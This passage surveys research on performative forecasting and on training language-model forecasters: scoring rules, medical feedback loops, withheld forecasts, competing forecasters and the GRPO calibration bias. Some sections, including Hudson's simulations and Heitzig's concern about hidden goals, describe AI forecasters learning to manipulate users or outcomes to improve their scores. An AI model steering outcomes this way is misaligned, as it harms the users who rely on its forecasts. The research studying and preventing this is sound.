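The opposite difficulty is that there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified Covid forecast in which every possible announcement is wrong. If the announced chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the outbreak. Otherwise, it does nothing and the outbreak happens.

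This happens only because f jumps at 50%. A continuous f always has a fixed point, where f(q) = q, because its graph has to meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to answer him in 1954. Perdomo (2025) retells this debate in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and proves that a forecaster can efficiently find nearly calibrated forecasts by randomizing, even when f jumps. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce slightly more or slightly less than 50% at random, and the outbreak would happen about half the time.

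Performative forecasts may be useless even when they are perfectly calibrated. Perdomo proves that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible expected loss. The 50% forecast in the table is a simple example.

Boeken and colleagues instead recommend forecasting the outbreak separately for each policy. The chance of an outbreak is 0% with distancing and 100% without it, and both forecasts stay correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. But it again gives the forecaster an incentive to steer the user toward the more predictable action, which Boeken and colleagues prove ordinary scoring rules can't remove in general.

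Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that a capable AI system could choose among several fixed points to suit hidden goals. Heitzig proposes removing that choice with a fixed rule, under which the system reports the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however a reader narrows it down. Under some assumptions, this set is the range from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. If f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q and the event would have a 30% chance without a forecast, the answer is "30% to 50%". The proposal is purely theoretical. Its answers are less precise than a single probability, and proper scoring rules are hard to apply to ranges.

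### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper score could make honest reporting worthwhile. In the graph of expected scores used earlier to construct proper rules, the steepness of the curve determines how much a forecaster gains by making the event more likely, and the curvature determines how much it loses by misreporting. The error stays small if the curvature is large relative to the steepness everywhere, as it is for an exponential curve.

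Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for questions with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f, a proper score can make the error as small as the developer likes. When f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, one such score leads the forecaster to announce 55%, which makes the event 54% likely. However, this score penalizes a small misreport over 600,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half, so a model trained on it might learn almost nothing about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for every score with this guarantee, the penalties for misreporting become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

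They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with 948 randomly generated ways for the forecast to influence the outcome. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.100 from the resulting probabilities, equivalent, for example, to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. Its average distance to the fixed point was 0.152. These figures depend on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes in the simulations, so they don't indicate how large the errors would be in practice.

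In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits that penalize forecasters for misreporting. In the earlier example, where the honest report was 70% and the best-scoring one 77%, an expected penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and 70% lowers the best-scoring report to 72.5%. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 70.4%. Chan proves that no penalty eliminates the error completely while a strictly proper score is still used, except when the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Replacing the score with a constant fee does eliminate the error, because only the audit then depends on the report.

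But an auditor who can measure the gap already knows the probability and hardly needs the forecaster. Chan acknowledges this difficulty, and also that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Chan's definition of honesty is another problem, because it requires reporting the probability as it stood before the forecast had any effect. In one of Chan's models, a forecast of near-certain victory keeps a candidate's supporters at home, so an "honest" forecast of 90% leaves the candidate with a 64% chance of winning.

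Boeken and colleagues would score only the loss from misreporting, (q − f(q))², so that making the event more predictable earns nothing. If n similar cases receive the same forecast q and the event happens in a share ȳ of them, an unbiased estimate of this loss is

(ȳ − q)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

With f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, the expected loss is zero for announcing 50% and 0.01 for announcing 100%, so the honest forecast now has the lower expected loss. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, so it suits hospital patients better than interest-rate decisions. It is also noisy. With ten cases and an honest forecast of 50%, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.037, nearly four times the difference it has to detect. Every fixed point has the same expected loss, so this score doesn't help choose among them.

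A developer can also keep the same score and change the training. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, observes many outcomes, trains the model to match them and then publishes again. In the first example, a forecast starting at 90% would move to 82%, then 75.6%, and so on toward 50%. Each update treats the outcomes as given, so it never rewards the model for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods reach fixed points under suitable conditions. In the bank example, the starting forecast determines which fixed point the model reaches. A forecast that starts between 10% and 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts between 60% and 90% rises to 90%. This training protects against deliberate steering, but the bank's fate would depend on the model's first guess, which depositors might not like.

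### A medical model that does harm and looks accurate

Medical forecasts can cause harm even when no one has an incentive to manipulate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives all its end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy.

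Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help and continues to give it to those it doesn't help. The following invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind, show how this affects the scores.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours (forecast 60%) | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours (forecast 40%) | 40 | 20 |
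| Chance of ranking a random survivor above a random non-survivor | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's discrimination and Brier score both improve, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more and the deaths are easier to predict. Calibration gets worse, since only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of surviving do so. But if the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will forecast 20% for those patients and be well calibrated again, which will seem to justify withholding treatment.

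*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle involving a machine that adds oxygen to patients' blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital requires at least 10%, so it doesn't offer them the machine, and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. Even if the machine improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will never show it, because these patients aren't offered the machine.

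These cases are hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues report that doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, specifically to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who seem likely to do badly. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the researchers also found harmful models whose ranking score rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical records and after doctors start to use it, then for every type of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. If the model forecasts 40% survival for a group and is calibrated at both stages, then 40% of that group survived before doctors used the model and 40% survive after. A hospital that requires good calibration at both stages is therefore asking for a model that doesn't change outcomes.

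The theorem covers a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. A real model may give the same forecast to many kinds of patient, so some could benefit and others suffer while the overall frequency stayed the same. Good calibration after deployment would then be even less reassuring, because it wouldn't show that the model was harmless.

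### A warning that works and looks wrong

The opposite happens when a warning leads doctors to give effective treatment. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death and another 100 a 10% risk, and is right about both groups. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and cut its deaths from 40 to 20. The model now appears to overestimate that group's risk twofold, and its chance of ranking a random patient who dies above a random survivor falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

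A hospital that judged the model by these figures might remove it, and patients would die as a result. Retraining could be just as bad, because the new model would give the same patients a 20% risk. If doctors treated only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and its deaths would rise back to 40. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models prompting the most successful treatments may look the least accurate.

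*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, many of the pessimistic forecasts turn out wrong, as the districts intended.

A change in discrimination can therefore mean either harm or benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, under the simple assumptions of their theorems, two facts about the treatment policy determine which.

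| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | Discrimination rises | Discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the successful warning in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to investigate a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial.

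### Withholding some forecasts

One remedy is to hide a random selection of forecasts from everyone who could act on them, and score only those. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this for advanced AI systems in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). With a small probability, the system's answer goes only to an automated checker, which scores it against the outcome. Otherwise people read the answer and the system gets no reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the scheme as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". The forecaster can't earn anything by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

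The forecaster's best report is then the probability of the event if nobody sees the forecast. Heitzig objects that this probability describes the wrong situation for anyone who does see the forecast. If the event has a 30% chance without a forecast and f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, publishing 30% raises the chance to 34%. The objection is serious for a depositor, who wants to know whether there will be a bank run after everyone has read the forecast. It matters much less to a doctor deciding whether to intervene, because the doctor needs to know the risk under usual care.

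Scoring only withheld forecasts requires a large number of forecasts. If a developer withholds 1% of them, getting the 660 outcomes needed to tell a correct 70% forecast from one of 80% would take 66,000 forecasts. Withholding a larger share would reduce that total but deprive more people of useful warnings. The method also fails if a withheld forecast leaks, or if forecasts in some cases influence what people do in others. A doctor who has learned from earlier alerts may treat the next patient differently even without one. For a public event such as a bank run, a newspaper must withhold the forecast from all its readers.

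*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a speculative concern about asking very capable models to predict a world in which people ignore their output. A model might take such a world as evidence that something odd had happened, such as another AI system tampering with the random draw. This concern hardly applies to a hospital that hides alerts at random.

### Trials that measure patients' outcomes

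Forecasts withheld from doctors can show whether a model is accurate, but a hospital also needs to know whether using the model helps patients. It can find out by comparing patients whose doctors see the forecasts with patients whose doctors don't.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians in Taiwan. An AI system used each patient's electrocardiogram to estimate their risk of death. Doctors received a report for patients in the intervention group, with a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. At any given time, the death rate in the intervention group was about 17% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%). Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, it was 31% lower, and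 those patients also received more intensive care.

This is direct evidence that a deployed AI forecast changed the outcomes it predicted. The control group also provided a fair test of the model, because doctors saw no alerts for those patients. Control patients whom the model rated as high risk were clearly more likely to die than other control patients. If Lin and colleagues had tested the model only on patients with alerts, it would have looked less accurate because the alerts saved lives.

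The evidence isn't overwhelming. The interval for the overall effect nearly includes zero, and Lin and colleagues don't know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Some of them may also profit from use of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, identifies this as the only randomized trial it covered that reported lower mortality as its main result.

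Another trial tested AI alerts that used electrocardiograms to detect hearts that pump weakly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.5% in the group without them, which is not a significant difference. About 17% of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound, the natural follow-up test. The alerts apparently didn't change what doctors did, so they had little chance to affect patients' outcomes.

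Trials like these need about 12,000 patients in each group to have 80% power to detect a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%. If the alerts do save seven lives per 1,000 patients, withholding them means seven more deaths for every 1,000 patients in the control group. Withholding them is easier to justify before anyone knows whether they work.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomize whole hospitals or teams, so that doctors treating the control patients never see the forecasts and can't be influenced by them. These trials usually need even more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. By the time a trial ends, years later, the hospital may be using a newer model. The result also depends on how the researchers set up the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025)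 argues that people may respond differently to a model depending on how often it raises an alarm, how often it is right and how the researchers decide which cases get its advice. A successful trial is therefore evidence only for the model it tested, used as it was in the trial.

### Making two forecasters compete

Random withholding is impractical for a one-off decision. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* offers an alternative for users who choose between actions. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts for every action, and the user takes the action with the most favorable forecast from any forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its proper score for that action minus the average score of its rivals. The scores are zero-sum, so one forecaster can gain only at the others' expense.

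The example from the previous section shows why this helps. Action A succeeds with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, and a lone forecaster gains by reporting a 0% chance for A. The table shows what happens with two forecasters. The last column is forecaster 2's expected Brier loss minus forecaster 1's, so a positive number means forecaster 1 has the lower expected loss.

| Forecaster 1 (A, B) | Forecaster 2 (A, B) | Action taken | Forecaster 1's expected score |
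|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | A | 0 |
| 0%, 10% | 60%, 10% | A | −0.36 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 10% | B | −0.64 |
| 0%, 10% | 0%, 10% | B | 0 |
| 60%, 10% | 0%, 10% | A | +0.36 |

A single forecaster can't steer the user away from A by understating it, because the user still sees the rival's forecast of 60%. It can get the user to choose B only by exaggerating its forecast for B, and the rival then scores better. If both understate A, neither gains an advantage, because both benefit equally from the easier question. Either can then win by forecasting A accurately.

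Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report) the user takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The user doesn't have to take bad actions at random, although forecasts for the actions not taken may be somewhat wrong. A user who wants those forecasts to be honest too can choose at random among only the actions they would be willing to take.

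Without the assumption of equal knowledge, one forecaster can gain by steering the user to a worse action. Suppose both forecasters know that A has a 60% chance, but only the first knows that B has a 55% chance, while the second believes it is 20%. If both report what they believe, the user takes A and both have an expected score of zero. If the first forecaster instead gives B 61%, the user takes B. The first forecaster's expected loss is then 0.251 against the second's 0.370, for an expected gain of 0.119. Using two copies of one model makes their knowledge more equal, but copies also share mistakes, and a mistake that both make lowers neither copy's score.

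Competition also doesn't fix an unconditional forecast. With f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, suppose a newspaper publishes the first forecaster's number while the second honestly reports 50%. If the first announces 100%, its expected loss is 0.10 and its rival's is 0.25. Users therefore have to ask about specific actions, and describe them fully enough that the forecast can't affect the outcome in another way. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants but not dishes, so a pessimistic forecast could still lead the professor to order something cheap. A more detailed list of actions may be very long, but the user can search it by repeatedly comparing two halves, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

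Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated user, deliberately using a training algorithm that rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. Models trained on the ordinary log score learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. They became the most accurate on the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and one version reduced it faster than removing the reward for influence did. The two forecasters in that version were slightly different variants of the same model and disagreed a little. This suggests that the method can work even when forecasters differ slightly in what they know.

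Developers wouldn't normally reward influence so directly. Hudson suggests that such influence could still arise if a model searched for the announcement with the best expected score, or if developers repeatedly kept whichever deployed version had scored best. The second could happen without anyone intending it, because a version that happened to make events more predictable would tend to score best. The trial in Taiwan shows that real AI forecasts can change outcomes, but it doesn't show a model doing so to improve its score. The evidence for that comes from theory and small simulations like Hudson's.

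## Training a language model on realized outcomes

Hudson's simulated forecasters learned to manipulate outcomes because doing so increased their reward. Developers of real forecasters mostly train on past events, which a new forecast can't influence, so a proper score should reward only honest probabilities. But the training algorithm processes the scores before updating the model, and one common way of processing them removes the incentive for honesty.

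### One training step

In a typical procedure, *Future-as-Label* trains Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news.

1. A program selects 32 questions. Each has a forecast date, and the model receives only news published by that date.

2. The model answers each question four times. It chooses its words partly at random, so it produces four different chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability.

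3. The program retrieves the outcome and calculates the log score of each forecast. It limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one failed prediction can't score minus infinity.

4. The program subtracts the average of the four scores from each score. The difference is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the forecast beat the group's average.

5. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The adjustment applies to every word of an answer, including the reasoning, although the score depends only on the final number.

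In group-relative training, the model forecasts the same question several times, and each forecast's advantage is based on how its score compares with the group's average. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Comparing forecasts on the same question removes some of the luck, because a surprising outcome lowers all the scores and their average together. But the algorithm learns only from differences within the group. If a group has four forecasts and all are 70%, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

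Thinking Machines' public recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, uses 16 questions per training step and 32 forecasts per question. It goes through its 1,024 training questions twice, but most of the improvement comes in the first pass. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one pass, in date order, because the model would already have learned the outcomes by a second pass.

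### How dividing by the spread breaks a proper score

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how spread out they are. This keeps updates for different questions at a similar size.

Dividing by the standard deviation does less harm in mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. It scales all the advantages for a problem equally, so the best answer stays the best. An uncertain event has two possible outcomes, and the standard deviation usually differs between them, so the scaling does too.

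A group of two forecasts shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the model answers 70% once and 90% once. Both scores lie the same distance from their average, and that distance is also their standard deviation. After the division, the forecast closer to the outcome always has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1, however large or small the gap between their scores was. If the event has probability p, the 90% forecast is the closer one with probability p, so its expected advantage is

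p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The higher forecast's average gain is positive whenever p, the true probability of the event, is above one half. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 90% gains 0.4 on average and the correct forecast of 70% loses 0.4. A forecast of 98% would also beat one of 90%, so forecasts drift toward 100%, or toward 0% when p is below one half. The linear score, which isn't proper, rewards exaggeration in the same way.

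Subtracting the average without dividing keeps the incentive for honesty. If the two forecasts are a and b, with b the higher, the expected advantage of b under the Brier score is

(b − a)(p − (a + b)/2)

This is positive only if p is above the midpoint between the two forecasts, which means that b, the higher forecast, is closer to p. With forecasts of 70% and 90% and p = 0.7, it is −0.02, so training favours the honest forecast of 70%.

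Larger groups preserve some information about the size of errors, but not enough. The table shows a group of four forecasts of an event with a true probability of 70%, with the Brier score as the reward.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.018 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.013 | −0.09 |
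| 70% | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.023 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.018 | +0.46 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores changes the best forecast from 70% to 90%. The standard deviation is 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it doesn't, because high forecasts get similar scores when they are right and very different scores when they are wrong. The division therefore increases the small gains from overconfidence relative to the large penalties.

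*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident. When a large group of forecasts lies close together, the paper's formula implies that training pulls the model toward the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently states. For an event with a 70% chance, a model that states 70% is pulled toward 84%, and once there, toward 93%. The paper also proves that subtracting the average alone changes only the size of the expected update, making it a quarter smaller with four answers.

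The division can distort forecasts differently when a question has more than two possible answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that it can then make the probabilities too extreme or too even, or shift probability from one answer to another, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome.

### The division in practice

Bereket and Leskovec tested their explanation on 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. After training with standard GRPO, a tiny model gave only forecasts of 1% or 99%, the most extreme it could give. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. Accuracy after rounding was 75% in both cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the miscalibration.

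Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of gene experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, and 0.036 with GRPO without that division. PPO and another algorithm that doesn't divide did about as well as the modified GRPO. A careful developer would see a smaller gap, because the researchers deliberately continued the standard run after its results on validation data had begun to fall, to see where it ended up.

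Turtel and colleagues found a similar effect with Polymarket questions. The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, while the one trained without the division put 7.9% there. Extreme forecasts can be justified, since many events on Polymarket are close to certain, but some of the model's reasoning didn't support its numbers. In one answer it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

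Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on a large model. They compared otherwise identical training runs with and without the division, once using the Brier score as the reward and once using the log score. In both comparisons, the division made both scores progressively worse but hardly affected how often the model's most likely answer was correct. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. Several later forecasting projects leave the division out.

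### Gains on yes-or-no questions

Training on realized outcomes with the rewards intact has improved forecasts in every major published experiment that used varied news questions. The table gives Brier scores from two of these experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | about 100,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
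| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 500 written from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |

Turtel and colleagues took about 10,000 of their training questions from Polymarket and generated the rest. They trained their best model with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts an estimate of the expected score instead of the group's average. The model scored 0.190, beating the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1, but it used the median of seven forecasts while o1 gave only one. An earlier version, trained on only the Polymarket questions and giving one forecast per question, scored 0.199, practically tied with o1. The market price scored 0.151, well ahead of all three.

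In a simulation, the model still made $52 on an outlay of $433 by buying one share of whichever side it considered underpriced on each of the 1,265 questions. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so the profit probably reflects real information. The model's $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. It could profit despite its worse Brier score because it bet one share every time, so it mattered only whether its forecast was above or below the market price, not by how much. Nearly all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

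The improvement in *Future-as-Label* is larger, but the original model forecast poorly. Its Brier score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions is barely better than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. Its calibration error was 0.218, which accounts for at least 0.218², or 0.047, of its Brier score. Correcting its probabilities alone could therefore have lowered the score to about 0.200, most of the way to the trained model's 0.179. Training halved the calibration error to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239.

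Training also improved a stronger starting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training it on about 10,000 questions. Other AI agents had already researched each question, and the model turned their findings into probabilities for when the event would happen. On a version of the log score where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. That is equivalent to raising the probability it gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on every question. Without the prepared research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

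The trained model also made different mistakes from the others. The best combination of five forecasts used two from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The test may have favored the trained model, because the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it had learned the outcomes of other events from the same months and later ones.

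### Five proper scores as rewards

All strictly proper scores favour the same forecast in expectation, but they can produce different models after limited training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different score as the reward for each copy. They left out the division by the standard deviation. They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because keeping the model close to the original sacrifices some forecasting quality.

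Three of the scores are the Brier score, the log score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability. The other two use Beta distributions to weight decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) puts 56% of its weight on thresholds below 20%. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight near 50% and puts less than 0.5% below 20%, compared with 20% for the Brier score.

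The table shows the results on 965 held-out questions. Discrimination is again the chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
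| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The model trained with the log reward had the best log score and the best calibration, while the model trained with the Brier reward had the best Brier score and the best discrimination. All five trained models beat the original. The Beta(8,8) reward did worst on most measures, which makes sense because only 28.5% of the events happened. Many good forecasts were therefore low, and this score hardly distinguishes between low forecasts.

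The results for the Brier and log rewards are too close to show which is better. The table comes from one training run per reward, and repeating a run with different random choices can change the result. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rewards, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, reversing their order in the table. Average discrimination was identical, and calibration was again better with the log reward.

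A more consistent difference appeared when a statistical model divided the improvement in Brier score into less bias, more information and less noise, meaning random variation unrelated to the outcome. Models trained on the Brier score gained more information, while models trained on the log score were less noisy. Noise matters less to a user who combines several forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161, a slightly larger improvement than the log-trained model's.

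The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so unequal computation complicates the comparison. All five models also used the same learning rate, which may suit some rewards better than others. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score limits the penalty on any single question.

### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

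Many language models learn from questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-reasoned correct answer, and sounding certain does not lower the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for both an answer and its confidence q that the answer is correct. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier loss from the usual reward:

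reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The log score would not work in place of the Brier score here because the model could earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would earn 0.

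Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the usual reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, it answered 62.1% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.03. On six unrelated sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.21 with RLCR. RLCR therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects too, but the remaining error was large.

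Confidence in an answer differs from the probability of a chance event. If a model is 70% confident that a city is a country's capital, it is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. The answer is fixed, so a model that knew more could be 100% confident. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain, even a perfect reading of today's evidence may leave a 30% chance of a dry day. Damani and colleagues' proof covers both kinds of uncertainty because it needs only a probability of being correct.

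During training, a model can usefully memorise a fact such as a country's capital, but if it memorises whether it rained on a past date, it learns nothing about forecasting and its confidence on that question will be misleading.

### Open-ended questions

Some forecasting questions, such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?", require the forecaster to give an answer as well as a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles. They argue that yes-or-no questions are poor training for reasoning because a model that reasons badly can still answer correctly half the time, whereas it will rarely guess the right name.

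The RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to guess on hard open-ended questions. Since the expected reward is p², a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained this way answered "Unknown" in about 40% of cases. They therefore added another point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without harming the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration much worse.

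The quality of the questions mattered as much as the reward. Many of the generated questions gave away their own answers, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 later questions, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size. The yes-or-no questions were necessary because training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on Metaculus.

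### Learning to search

In all these experiments, the model received its evidence in the prompt. Ye and colleagues also trained their model to find evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, searches a dated collection of news, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts the same event on several dates, and each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks.

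The results are Brier scores that sum the squared errors over every possible answer. This gives higher numbers than the ordinary Brier score, and spreading probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771 on this test. Training improved the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events from March to May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools. The crowd's forecasts were still much better, and on average gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability that AlphaBet did.

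A model trained on several dates per event did better than one trained on a single date per event, which scored 0.668. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event resolved, and small in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the reward on each date didn't depend on whether the notes improved later forecasts.

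Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at searching or at judging evidence by saving the articles that the original and trained models had found and giving both sets to several models. Every model forecast better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the original by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. Most of the measured gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and part of it from better default probabilities.

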